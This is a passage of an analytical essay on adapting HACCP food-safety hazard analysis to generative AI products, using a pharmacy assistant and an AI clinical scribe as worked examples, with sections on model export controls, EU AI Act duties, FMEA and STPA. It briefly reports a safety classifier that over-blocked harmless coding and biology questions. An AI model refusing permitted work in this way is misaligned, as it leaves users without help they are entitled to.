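On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of its Fable and Mythos models, including to foreign nationals. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after receiving the order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality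 in real time. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Careful builders probably lost little from the suspension, because the two models were three days old, so hardly anyone could have validated a narrow application on them, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that the risk was greater for products that automatically adopted the latest model. It advises companies to check whether any model names, aliases or fallback rules could route requests to the suspended models, to consider whether a substitute needs further validation, and to record which substitute they use.

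A future order could cover an older model that many products depend on. The pharmacy should therefore validate a second model in advance, preferably from another developer, and repeat the main tests on it whenever the application changes. If the pharmacy has no validated substitute, it should show customers the approved fallback message until it does.

The return of Fable 5 caused a different problem, because Anthropic had changed the service without changing the model's name. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks potentially dangerous requests. In over 99% of cases, the classifier blocked the technique that had led to the order, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. *Fable's return and fallout* also reports complaints from some users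 that the model now censored basic biology questions. Anthropic later rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

A pharmacy's assistant could have refused different questions at different times even though the pharmacy used Fable 5 throughout and its log showed the same version name. The version name is like a lot code on flour, which would be of little use if the miller could alter the flour after delivery. The log should record which model actually answered, wherever the developer reports this. Staff should also run the fixed test questions every week, even when the pharmacy has changed nothing.

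### What EU law requires developers to tell builders

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give builders enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal obligations. The duty is subject to protections for trade secrets. Open-source models are exempt unless the law classes them as posing systemic risk.

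The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, usage policy, release date, architecture, size, input and output formats, and licence. Developers must also describe how to integrate the model and what data they used to train and test it. The list does not include test results or error rates. The pharmacy would learn how much text the model accepts, but not how often it misreads a leaflet. No developer could supply that error rate in advance, because it depends partly on the pharmacy's leaflets and instructions.

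The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which developers can use to comply, shows which items are for builders and which are only for authorities. The description of how the developer trained the model and the evidence of the model's authenticity are only for authorities. A builder therefore has no equivalent of the supplement maker's identity test.

The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further. Its *Transparency Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, commits developers who sign the code to answer builders' requests for additional necessary information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. They also promise to update the documentation for new versions and keep old copies for ten years. The right to ask is probably more useful to the pharmacy than the standard list. The pharmacy could ask whether the developer had changed a safety filter, though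 the developer might reply that this was confidential or not necessary.

These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement starts a year later (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). This delay will have limited effect, since Anthropic no longer offers any model from before August 2025 and OpenAI plans to shut down o3 and GPT-4o by mid-January 2027.

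Builders can report a developer through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission keeps complaints confidential but does not accept anonymous ones, and a small company may hesitate to accuse a supplier on which its whole product depends. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). As of December 2026, builders of high-risk systems can already ask developers for information they will need to comply with those rules.

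### Validating the product or the model

The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, convened experts to discuss what AI regulation could learn from the FDA's control of drugs and medical devices. Its memo argues that the FDA's approach carries over best to finished applications, where safety and effectiveness are easiest to validate. Validating a foundation model would require identifying every possible harm in advance, which may be impossible. The memo notes that the participants did not always agree.

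The pharmacy's assistant supports this argument. Its builder can hope to list most of its hazards, but the model's developer would have to foresee every use of the model, including pharmacy assistants, recipe generators and eating disorder chatbots.

The main objection is that builders cannot inspect what they buy. A builder who finds no faults in a sample of 2,995 answers may still miss a rare reaction to unusual input, and cannot detect a filter that the developer will add next month. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public information about leading developers is not enough to judge their safety claims, and that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than food supply chains. They want independent auditors to have access to confidential information. They also want new reviews after major changes, because an audit's findings can become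 misleading within days or weeks.

Food law suggests a way to divide the work between the pharmacy and the model's developer. The pharmacy controls doses itself, like a company that roasts its own peanuts, because its code inserts the approved sentence whichever model it uses. But it relies on the model to ignore a planted instruction, or not to reassure someone whose chest pain needs a doctor, much as a buyer of roasted peanuts relies on the roaster. An audit of the developer would help with those hazards, and one good audit could serve thousands of builders, although much would depend on who paid the auditor, as it does with food audits.

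AI Now's argument is therefore stronger for hazards the builder controls than for those it leaves to the model. The memo partly addresses this limitation where it states that evaluating applications will require clear documentation of the underlying models. But even a complete inspection of the model would not show the pharmacy how often its own assistant gives dangerous advice, so audits of developers can supplement product-level validation but not replace it.

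### Prerequisite programmes for an AI application

A food plant's prerequisite programmes include supplier checks, and the pharmacy would need a similar set of programmes. The list below draws partly on the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), which covers training, logs and traceability between model versions and deployed systems.

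- **Access control:** Only named staff can edit the instructions, leaflets and approved sentences, and a second person approves each edit.
- **Version control:** The pharmacy keeps every version of its instructions, settings, documents and test results on its own systems. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of its stored prompts and its testing tool for 30 November 2026, so builders who relied on them had to move their material.
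- **Logging:** Each record links an answer to the model, instructions and leaflet that produced it.
- **Staff training:** Pharmacists practise grading answers that contain known errors, and the people who edit instructions learn which edits have caused harm elsewhere.
- **Supplier management:** A named person reads system cards and retirement notices, and contracts require intermediaries to announce changes in advance.
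- **Document upkeep:** Someone regularly checks whether manufacturers have issued new leaflets.
- **Complaint handling:** Staff pass any complaint about a dose or a missing warning to a pharmacist the same day.

The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. None of these programmes has evidence comparable to the survey in which meat plant operators credited sanitation with reducing pathogens, but most are ordinary good software practice and cost little.

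The pharmacy should not rely on these programmes to control a severe hazard merely because they exist. Boar's Head made that mistake when it relied on sanitation to control *Listeria*. Document upkeep is the most worrying case. If a manufacturer lowers a maximum dose and nobody updates the approved sentence, the assistant will show the old dose and the check will pass it every time. The pharmacy could treat document upkeep as a preventive control. The software would then block every answer about a medicine unless a pharmacist had compared the approved sentences for that medicine with the manufacturer's current leaflet in the past month.

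## Hazard analysis methods already applied to AI

Researchers and companies have already tried FMEA, STPA and several looser methods on AI, so HACCP is worth adopting only if it adds something those methods lack.

### FMEA on one component

An FMEA team works from the parts of a system towards the harm, following the same steps for each component:

1. State what the component is supposed to do.
2. List the ways it could fail to do it, called failure modes.
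3. Work out what each failure would do to the rest of the system and to the user.
4. List the likely causes and any check that might catch the failure.
5. Score each failure mode, deal with the worst, and score again.

Many teams score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection score means the failure would probably go unnoticed. The table applies this to the software that finds leaflets for the pharmacy's assistant, with scores invented for illustration.

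| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attaches the adult leaflet to a question about a child | A parent may read adult advice | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| Attaches an out-of-date leaflet | A new warning is missing | 8 | 2 | 9 | 144 |
| Attaches nothing | The customer sees the fallback message | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

The team would start with the adult leaflet. If it added code that compares the leaflet's age group with the age the parent gave, and lowered the detection score from 7 to 2, the risk priority number would fall to 54 and the out-of-date leaflet would become the most urgent problem.

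Multiplying the scores can mislead because they are only ranks. A fatal failure that is very rare and hard to notice might score 10 × 1 × 9 = 90, while a minor failure might score 3 × 6 × 6 = 108. A careful team therefore addresses the most severe effects whatever their total.

A bigger limitation of FMEA is that harm can occur when no component has failed, as in the Tesla crash. An FMEA team could go through every part of the assistant and still miss the risk to a pregnant customer who asks about ibuprofen.

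### STPA on one control action

An STPA team starts from the harm and works back to the people and machines that could have prevented it. The method has four steps.

**The team defines the losses and hazards.** For the pharmacy, the loss is an injured customer. STPA uses "hazard" more broadly to mean a dangerous state of the system, which here is a customer relying on advice that is unsafe for them. The team also draws a boundary around what it can influence. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a roofing company, which can put fences on the roof it is repairing but not on the neighbour's.

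**It draws the control structure.** A controller is a person, organisation or piece of software that acts on something and gets feedback from it. The pharmacy's assistant influences the customer through answers and referrals, and its only feedback is what the customer types. The pharmacist controls the assistant by approving sentences or switching it off, and gets feedback from complaints and graded samples.

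**It looks for unsafe control actions.** The team takes each action and considers four ways it could be unsafe. For the action "refer the customer to a pharmacist", the results might look like this:

| Problem | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The action is missing | A pregnant customer gets a dose of ibuprofen and no referral |
| The action is wrong in the circumstances | A child has swallowed tablets, and the assistant refers the parent to a pharmacist instead of the emergency services |
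| The timing or order is wrong | The referral comes after the dose, when the customer has stopped reading |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The assistant makes one referral, then answers the next question as usual |

The team then works out loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action could happen. Each controller acts on a process model, which is its picture of what it controls. The assistant fails to refer the pregnant customer because its process model is of a healthy adult, and nothing she typed contradicts that. The team can then require the assistant to ask about pregnancy before giving a dose.

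The HACCP decision tree led to the same question, but only because the team had already listed the pregnant customer as a case. With STPA, the team can discover that case while looking for missing feedback.

STPA can also cover institutions. Dobbe applies the idea of a process model to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly based on automated risk scores. Dobbe argues that the process model should have included what a false accusation would do to a family, and that the safeguards should have included a way to contest it. This diagnosis is plausible, but Dobbe made it after the scandal, when the missing feedback was much easier to see.

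### OpenAI's ratings for Codex

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) included a short hazard analysis of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code to write programs. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues published a fuller version in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). They analysed the interface through which customers would use the model and used a general system hazard analysis instead of FMEA or STPA.

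"A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" starts by testing what Codex could do, because a team can't judge how likely a misuse is without knowing whether the model is capable of it. Codex handled relations among two or three variables but struggled with four or more, and it did badly on programs that run several processes at once.

The team then rated hazards by severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and by likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The two ratings together determined who could accept the risk.

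| Decision | Ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Stop and fix immediately | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A |
| Senior management accepts or rejects the risk | 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C |
| Acceptable after management review | 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B |
| Acceptable without review | 4C, 4D, 4E |

One hazard was that Codex would add more bugs when a programmer's code already contained one. The team rated this 2B, a level that required OpenAI to stop. It estimated that controls such as security analysis tools and better documentation would reduce the rating to 2C, a level that OpenAI's managers could accept.

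The table's accuracy depends on such estimates, and Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that they often lacked data on probability. One of the rougher ratings was for the risk that Codex would help someone build a weapons or aerospace system. It got a 1E, because the model could write only small, tightly specified programs. Limits on how often customers could call the model, and on some of the code it could generate, then reduced the rating to 3E. This lowered the severity rating, although such limits should affect how likely a weapon is rather than how deadly. The original "improbable" is also out of date, because models now write much larger programs. The framework requires regular re-testing to account for such changes.

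OpenAI's severity scale also covered discrimination, manipulation and radicalisation, which are outside HACCP's definition of a hazard. The decision rule is the useful part for the pharmacy. A fatal overdose belongs in category 1, so the risk of one would be acceptable only after management review, and only if the team could justify rating it improbable. Clinical safety standards for health software use similar ratings.

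The analysis covers much of HACCP's first principle and some of its verification. But it sets no measurable limit that each output must meet, and Khlaaf and colleagues do not report whether the controls reduced harm.

### Hazards outside the model

*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, considers a system much like the pharmacy's. The tool would answer staff officers' questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages. The loss is a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard is a wrong answer.

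The analysis produced 17 unsafe control actions. In one, the search finds no relevant record although one exists, and in another, the human user does not oversee the output. In January 2024, Schulker compared the list with the kinds of tests that researchers publish for language models. Some kinds of test were irrelevant to the losses, and the research literature offered no way to measure the risk of leaks or unauthorised access. Security tests have multiplied since, but the comparison is still worth making because a pharmacy could easily choose a model for its medical exam scores, which are weak evidence of whether it will leave out a warning.

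Eleven of the 17 actions concern the embedding model, the search or the language model, and only one concerns something a person does. Entries such as "LLM provides response too late" would fit just as well in an FMEA. A team can follow the steps of STPA and still look mainly at components. The slides do not report any test of whether the analysis made the tool safer.

Rismani and colleagues went further beyond the model with a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which adapts STPA for teams that develop AI. They built it from three case studies:

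- a statistical model in the Netherlands that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis
- a system in Canada that learns how much insulin to give a person with diabetes
- image generators that artists use for storyboards

For the insulin case, Rismani met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The sepsis analysis relied mainly on a published paper and one meeting with the developer.

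In the sepsis case, the wider view can reveal dangers that a test of the model's accuracy might miss. A baby could die because a doctor misunderstood an alarm or trusted it too much. The hospital's rules also matter, because doctors control the decision if they may ignore the alarm, but the software in effect controls the doctors if the hospital requires them to act on it. PHASE therefore lets the same component be a controller in one diagram and controlled in another.

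PHASE also adds a type of loss scenario, uncommon in traditional STPA, in which a model's abilities or uses change faster than the safeguards around it. The eating disorder chatbot Tessa is an example, since its supplier added generated answers to a product that researchers had tested with fixed ones. A PHASE team would have had a reason to ask who would tell NEDA about such a change.

PHASE depends heavily on the analysts. They decide which losses count, and the guideline recommends four to six and no more than ten. They can also leave out the social factors that PHASE is meant to bring in. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts work separately and compare their lists, but the case studies did not test how closely the lists would agree. Rismani carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against earlier research and with experts. Students on a graduate course then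 tried the guideline, which helped improve its wording. These checks and trials did not measure how many hazards PHASE finds that another method would miss.

The closest thing to a comparison is an earlier exercise in which the PHASE researchers applied both FMEA and STPA to image generators. They found STPA more structured and better at accounting for how a company organises its work. The exercise is informative because they tried both methods, but the same researchers later developed the STPA version.

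### From a list of hazards to a working control

A common complaint about STPA is how much work it takes, and a language model can produce long lists with little effort. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue that teams building any product with machine learning should do a hazard analysis, and that a language model can do much of it. Their example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, modelled on AllTrails' existing assistant.

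With help from GPT-4o, the researchers identified 20 groups with a stake in the chatbot, including local businesses and the organisations that manage trails. From these they derived 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The researchers then merged similar hazards, which left 50, and used the model to generate 10 to 15 possible controls for each.

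The list includes hazards that a team could easily overlook, such as sending people onto trails in dangerous conditions. But the merged version combines this with sending them through ecologically sensitive areas in a single entry. Protecting hikers requires different controls from protecting the environment, so merging the two hazards can hide the work that remains.

Hong and colleagues then developed controls for three hazards: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. They chose these to illustrate the method, not as the most important hazards. None of the three is likely to kill anyone, but recommending a trail during a storm might. HACCP would help here because it requires a team to judge the significance of each hazard. Without a ranking, a team with 50 hazards may well start with the ones that are easiest to fix.

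The work is presented as a position paper and contains no comparison with an expert's analysis. It shows that listing hazards need not take months, which removes one common excuse for not doing it.

A later project that included Hong and Kästner derived a rule that software can enforce from one hazard. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses an assistant that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and mentions the reason in its email to colleagues. Nobody attacks the system, and each tool does what it was built to do.

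STPA led to a requirement that the assistant's emails contain no private information unless the user allows it. The researchers then defined this more precisely. The details of an event are private to its attendees, and no email may contain data that its recipient is not allowed to see. A second rule requires the assistant to notify every attendee after it changes an event. Software outside the model would check each use of a tool and block it, allow it or ask the user. A strict policy could forbid the assistant from sending any email after it has listed the calendar. A less strict one could hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

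The idea was checked with Alloy, which searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length in a simplified mathematical model of a system. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. The rules still allowed useful sequences, such as rescheduling a meeting and notifying the participants.

This is stronger evidence than a reviewer's opinion, but it applies only to the mathematical model. The researchers had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real assistant. The rules also depend on labels showing which data are private and what each tool can do. If an outside supplier labelled its tool wrongly, the check would enforce the wrong rule every time.

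The planned check on outgoing email closely resembles a CCP because it applies to every message, has a definite limit and stops any message that does not meet it. STPA helped the researchers find the hazard, but they then needed something close to HACCP to control it in daily use. They also argue that assistants for specific tasks are easier to secure than general ones, because developers can state precise requirements for them. This supports premise 3, though one small calendar assistant is not enough evidence to establish how widely the argument applies.

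### Borrowing from other industries

Safety engineers often calculate risk by listing everything that could go wrong and adding up the expected damage:

total risk per year = sum of (frequency of each event × its consequence)

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) describes this method running into the same problem with incident data that the pharmacy had. Nobody has a complete list of events for systems built on language models, or reliable frequencies, least of all for attacks. The paper proposes using a catalogue of more than 100 strategies that do not need such numbers. The strategies come from many fields, including medicine, aviation and military planning, and range from making a system fail into a safe state to training staff to question risky habits.

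A team narrows the list by considering how much damage a failure could do, what resources the team has, and whether anyone is likely to attack the system. A simple internal reporting tool may need only access control and a safe fallback. A complex or valuable product would justify a formal hazard analysis and monitoring after release.

Gutfraind and Bier describe an earlier project in which Shi and Gutfraind used the catalogue to look for ways to reduce hallucinations in a working system that answered questions from a collection of documents. The reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and the project had already considered or adopted another 31%. More than a dozen good new ideas made the checklist worth the team's time. But these ratings are opinions, and they don't show whether the system hallucinated less afterwards.

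ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering association, has a similar framework for language models that help make decisions in drug production. It places controls in sequence along the data flow so that each layer can compensate for the limits of the others. This resembles a HACCP flow diagram with several control points. One objection is that different checks often miss the same errors.

The most direct attempt to apply HACCP to software is the "Digital HACCP" that Bert Hubert, a Dutch software developer, proposes in his essay *Cybersecurity Is Like Food Safety*. He argues that organisations buy security products but neglect the daily work that makes them effective, like a kitchen that buys separate cutting boards for vegetables and then lets people cut chicken on them.

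Hubert's best example is a rule for hot food. A kitchen must keep the food at 57°C or above and check its temperature every four hours, or else label it with a discard time. Missing a check breaks the rule even if the food stayed hot. Hubert also observes that food companies cannot excuse themselves by saying a process is too complex to monitor, so he assumes they design processes they can monitor. Both ideas would suit the pharmacy. If the log has no dose check result for an answer, staff should treat that answer as a failure, and if nobody can monitor a feature, the pharmacy should consider leaving it out.

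The analogy is partly too favourable to the food industry. Hubert writes that nobody in the industry creates food safety departments because the whole factory is one, but the beef patty plant has quality control staff who check other people's work. Another problem with the analogy is that hackers, unlike germs, adapt to the defences. The essay has no worked plan, no critical limits for software and no evaluation, so it is best read as an argument about habits.

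A search of preprints and the web found no published evaluation of HACCP applied to a generative AI product. Companies may have tried it privately, and many probably use something similar without calling it HACCP. Without a published evaluation, the case for applying HACCP to generative AI has to rest on its record in food and on the analogy between food production and generative AI production.

### Language models as hazard analysts

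If language models can do hazard analysis well, small companies could afford methods that now require specialists. Diemert and Weber (2023) ran an early test in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*. They described three versions of a water heater to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3, and asked 78 questions based on STPA's list of unsafe control actions. One was whether switching the heater on too early could make the water hotter than 90°C. Both researchers knew STPA well, and they marked each word of the answers as useful, correct but unhelpful, or incorrect.

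Of the 78 answers, 50 contained something useful. Quality fell as the system became more complex. The share of incorrect words rose from about 11% for the simplest heater to about 36% for the most complex, and the share of useful words fell from about 49% to about 28%.

Those error rates are weak evidence about current models, but the wording of the prompt is still relevant. The researchers told ChatGPT that the description listed every dangerous event. In preliminary trials without this statement, its answers included other dangers, such as the water freezing. A team that wants new ideas should therefore not tell the model that its list is complete.

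Newer tools have the model fill in a form. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents an STPA tool that creates a separate box for every combination of controller, control action and type of error. The model must fill each box with an unsafe action or explain why none applies. For the pharmacy, two controllers with two actions each and four types of error would give 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 boxes. The model can't skip a combination, but it can still miss a controller or give a poor answer in a box.

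They also applied the tool to itself, because a model that helps with safety analysis can do damage by citing a standard that does not exist or writing a requirement too vague to test. Their STPA of such tools had produced eight rules for running them, such as logging every call and recording the exact model version. A pair of Claude models that included Opus 4.8 recovered all eight from a description of the tool, while a weaker pair recovered three. Better models probably make better analysts, but the researchers detected the rules by searching the output for certain phrases, and a language model used as a second judge agreed with that method only modestly (kappa = 0.39).

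With five vendors' models, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. These numbers are hard to interpret without an expert's list for comparison. A safety team most needs to know how many serious hazards the model missed, and a long list can make the team feel thorough without showing that.

*Can ChatGPT Reflect Professional HACCP Judgments?* (Konstantinidi, Stavropoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT's opinions about HACCP with those of professionals, but doesn't test whether it can analyze hazards. The study surveyed 90 people in Greece who work with HACCP, mostly in catering and hotels. Its 18 questions covered the barriers to HACCP, its benefits, and the usefulness of AI, each on a scale from 1 to 5. ChatGPT 4.1 then answered the same questions 30 times in each of five professional roles, such as auditor or production worker.

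The average scores were close, at 4.51 for ChatGPT and 4.31 for the professionals, and their ratings of the benefits agreed almost completely. ChatGPT rated most barriers as more serious than the professionals did, especially the cost of equipment and the lack of consultants, but rated the burden of paperwork lower. Its answers about AI were also more optimistic. The AI question with the largest gap was whether tools like ChatGPT could support HACCP decisions.

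The professionals' top complaint was staff turnover, which scored 4.59. A builder who relies on trained pharmacists to grade answers may likewise lose the people who know how to do it.

These scores don't measure whether ChatGPT can write a HACCP plan, because it never had to find a hazard or choose a critical limit. Konstantinidi and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against letting the model replace professionals in those tasks. They recommend a better test, in which models and experts work on the same realistic cases and researchers compare the results with a reference answer. Until someone runs that test, the safest use of a language model is to suggest hazards for people to consider. Rejecting a bad suggestion takes a few minutes, but missing a hazard may do much more harm. The team should write its own list first, so that the model's list adds to its thinking instead of directing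 it.

### What each method captures and misses

An STPA team can discover that nobody asks customers whether they are pregnant, and an FMEA team can discover that the search software fails when a leaflet has an unusual file name. Of the three methods, only HACCP gives staff a procedure for handling the system's next answer, through its monitoring and corrective actions.

A small company is unlikely to carry out three full analyses. It could spend an afternoon on an STPA diagram to find hazards that do not show in the text, use a short FMEA for the ordinary software, and write a HACCP plan for the few hazards it can check in every answer. This suggestion is based on what each method covers, and no study in this field has tested the combination.

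| | HACCP | FMEA | STPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Harmful content in the product | Each component | Losses that people want to prevent |
| What it captures well | Known hazards that a step can control, with a limit, monitoring and a planned response | Broken or unreliable parts, and what follows from each failure | Missing feedback, wrong assumptions, and harm when every part works |
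| What it tends to miss | Harm that depends on the reader or the organisation, and hazards nobody listed | Combinations of causes, and harm without a failure | How often a hazard occurs, and whether a particular output is acceptable |
| Pharmacy hazard it suits | A wrong dose in an answer | A search that attaches the wrong leaflet | A pregnant customer whom nobody asks |
| Main burden | Validation, monitoring and records | Long tables of failures, many of them trivial | Time, expertise and many judgement calls |
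| Evidence on generative AI | No published evaluation found | A comparison with STPA on image generators, by the developers of PHASE | Case studies and one check of a mathematical model, with no measured reduction in harm |

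## A worked HACCP plan for a clinical note summariser

A clinical note summariser, often called an AI scribe, records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note for the doctor to approve. It looks like a good candidate for HACCP because the note can be checked against the recording and a trained reader sees every draft. But approved sentences, which worked for the pharmacy's doses, are little help here because the note has to record whatever the patient said.

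### How often draft notes are wrong

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) reported the error rates quoted earlier, 1.47% for unsupported statements and 3.45% for omissions, in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 versions of a GPT-4 note-writing system on 25 consultations each, and two doctors compared every note with its transcript. The rate for unsupported statements is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the rate for omissions is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, which are much longer. On average, each note had about 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions.

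The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. 44% of the unsupported sentences were major, compared with 17% of the omissions. Major omissions were still more common overall, with about two for every three notes, compared with one major unsupported sentence for every five notes. About a third of the major omissions were in the category covering past illnesses, medicines, allergies, and family and social history. The study gives no separate rate for allergies.

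A revised prompt, which included the rule "Always document if drug allergies are present or not", cut major omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 notes. Another version had none, but with only 25 notes, that result is compatible with a true rate of one note in nine. Having the model list the facts before writing the note raised major omissions from 24 to 47, even though listing facts first was the best way to check a finished note for omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which sells a scribe, and the GPT-4 version they used dates from 2023.

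The best recent evidence is the census of commercial scribes by Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three products in the summer of 2026. Of the 565 notes, 31% contained at least one confirmed error, or 25% excluding invented names and dates, which a link to the patient's record might prevent. When they reviewed a subset of the notes again, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict the reviewing models were. An independent clinician agreed with all 12 confirmed errors in a sample but also thought four rejected ones were genuine, so the count may be too low.

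Errors about allergies and medicines were the largest group, with about 47 distinct cases. One note replaced the patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In another consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. The patient had chest pain, for which aspirin can be an urgent treatment.

Clinicians report similar problems. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), wrong medicine names, doses and instructions made up 18.5% of their safety-related feedback. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* used simulated medication histories and found that only 2% of data points were wrong, but one was a prawn allergy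 recorded as "nil known". A later reader would think someone had asked about allergies, which makes this error worse than a blank.

### What England requires

Two standards cover the clinical safety of health software in England. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. The current versions date from 2018. Health bodies must "have regard to" them, though a 2025 change in the law allows future versions to be mandatory. Focus groups for the review found that the standards lacked rules on AI and needed stronger monitoring of software after launch. The review's consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

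NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to ensure that users review and approve every output before acting on it. Organisations should also check that the supplier has completed DCB0129, then write their own safety case, hazard log and monitoring framework under DCB0160. The guidance also tells them to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and experience in the food industry suggests that this independence is valuable.

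Enforcement looks weaker. Suppliers certify themselves for a national registry, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that submissions are complete. As of May 2026, NHS England was still promising example hazard logs in *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 scribes were in use, none of them regulated as a medical device. A scribe counts as a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment.

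### Intended use and flow diagram

Suppose a company sells a scribe to general practices in England. The label (A) marks every number assumed for the company or its customers.

The tool drafts notes of English-language consultations between one doctor and one adult patient, in person or by telephone. It produces 10,000 notes a month (A). The doctor who saw the patient approves each note, and the tool does not suggest diagnoses or write prescriptions. The expected consumer, in HACCP terms, is whoever reads the note next. That person was usually not at the consultation and cannot tell what is missing from the note. Patient Safety Learning describes a patient who was wrongly invited to a diabetes screening appointment because an AI tool had generated false diagnoses.

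The company excludes consultations with an interpreter. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into its notes and another carried 12. A check against the English transcript would miss such errors because they are already in the transcript.

The flow diagram has eight steps:

1. A microphone records the consultation.
2. Speech recognition software produces a transcript.
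3. The application fetches the patient's medicines and allergies from their record.
4. The foundation model drafts a note from the transcript and the record.
5. Ordinary code checks the medicines and the allergy status.
6. The doctor edits and approves the note.
7. The application files it in the patient's record.
8. Other clinicians read it, and it becomes part of the record that step 3 draws on next time.

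The team then has to watch the process in a real surgery. It might find that doctors approve their notes at the end of the morning instead of after each patient, which the diagram doesn't show.

### The hazard table

The examples come from the census by Fox and colleagues.

| Hazard | Example | Possible harm | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented medicine | Ibuprofen became nifedipine | Wrong treatment or a dangerous combination | CCP 1 |
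| Omitted allergy | The patient answered the allergy question, but the note left the answer out | Severe reaction to a later prescription | CCP 2 |
| Invented allergy | An inaudible answer became an aspirin allergy | Doctors withhold a drug the patient needs | CCP 2 |
| Wrong dose | The note gave half the paracetamol dose the doctor had stated | Too little or too much medicine | The application shows the spoken words beside each dose |
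| Invented examination | The note of a telephone call described a physical examination | False reassurance | Code removes the examination section from notes of calls |
| Weakened warning | A reason to seek urgent help became routine follow-up | Late treatment | The doctor's review |

The team treats all six hazards as significant because each could seriously hurt someone and has already occurred in commercial products. Only the first three have a CCP. The weakened warning is the most worrying because catching it depends entirely on the doctor noticing a change of emphasis.

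### Two critical control points

**CCP 1 covers medicines.** A medicine's name stays in the draft only if it appears in the transcript and also in the patient's record or today's prescriptions. Otherwise the application blanks the name and plays the relevant few seconds of the recording, and the doctor types what was said. The application checks the record and prescriptions because speech recognition can get a name wrong. One note in the census had cetirizine, an antihistamine, in place of Cetraben, a skin cream. If that error was already in the transcript, checking against the transcript alone would not catch it.

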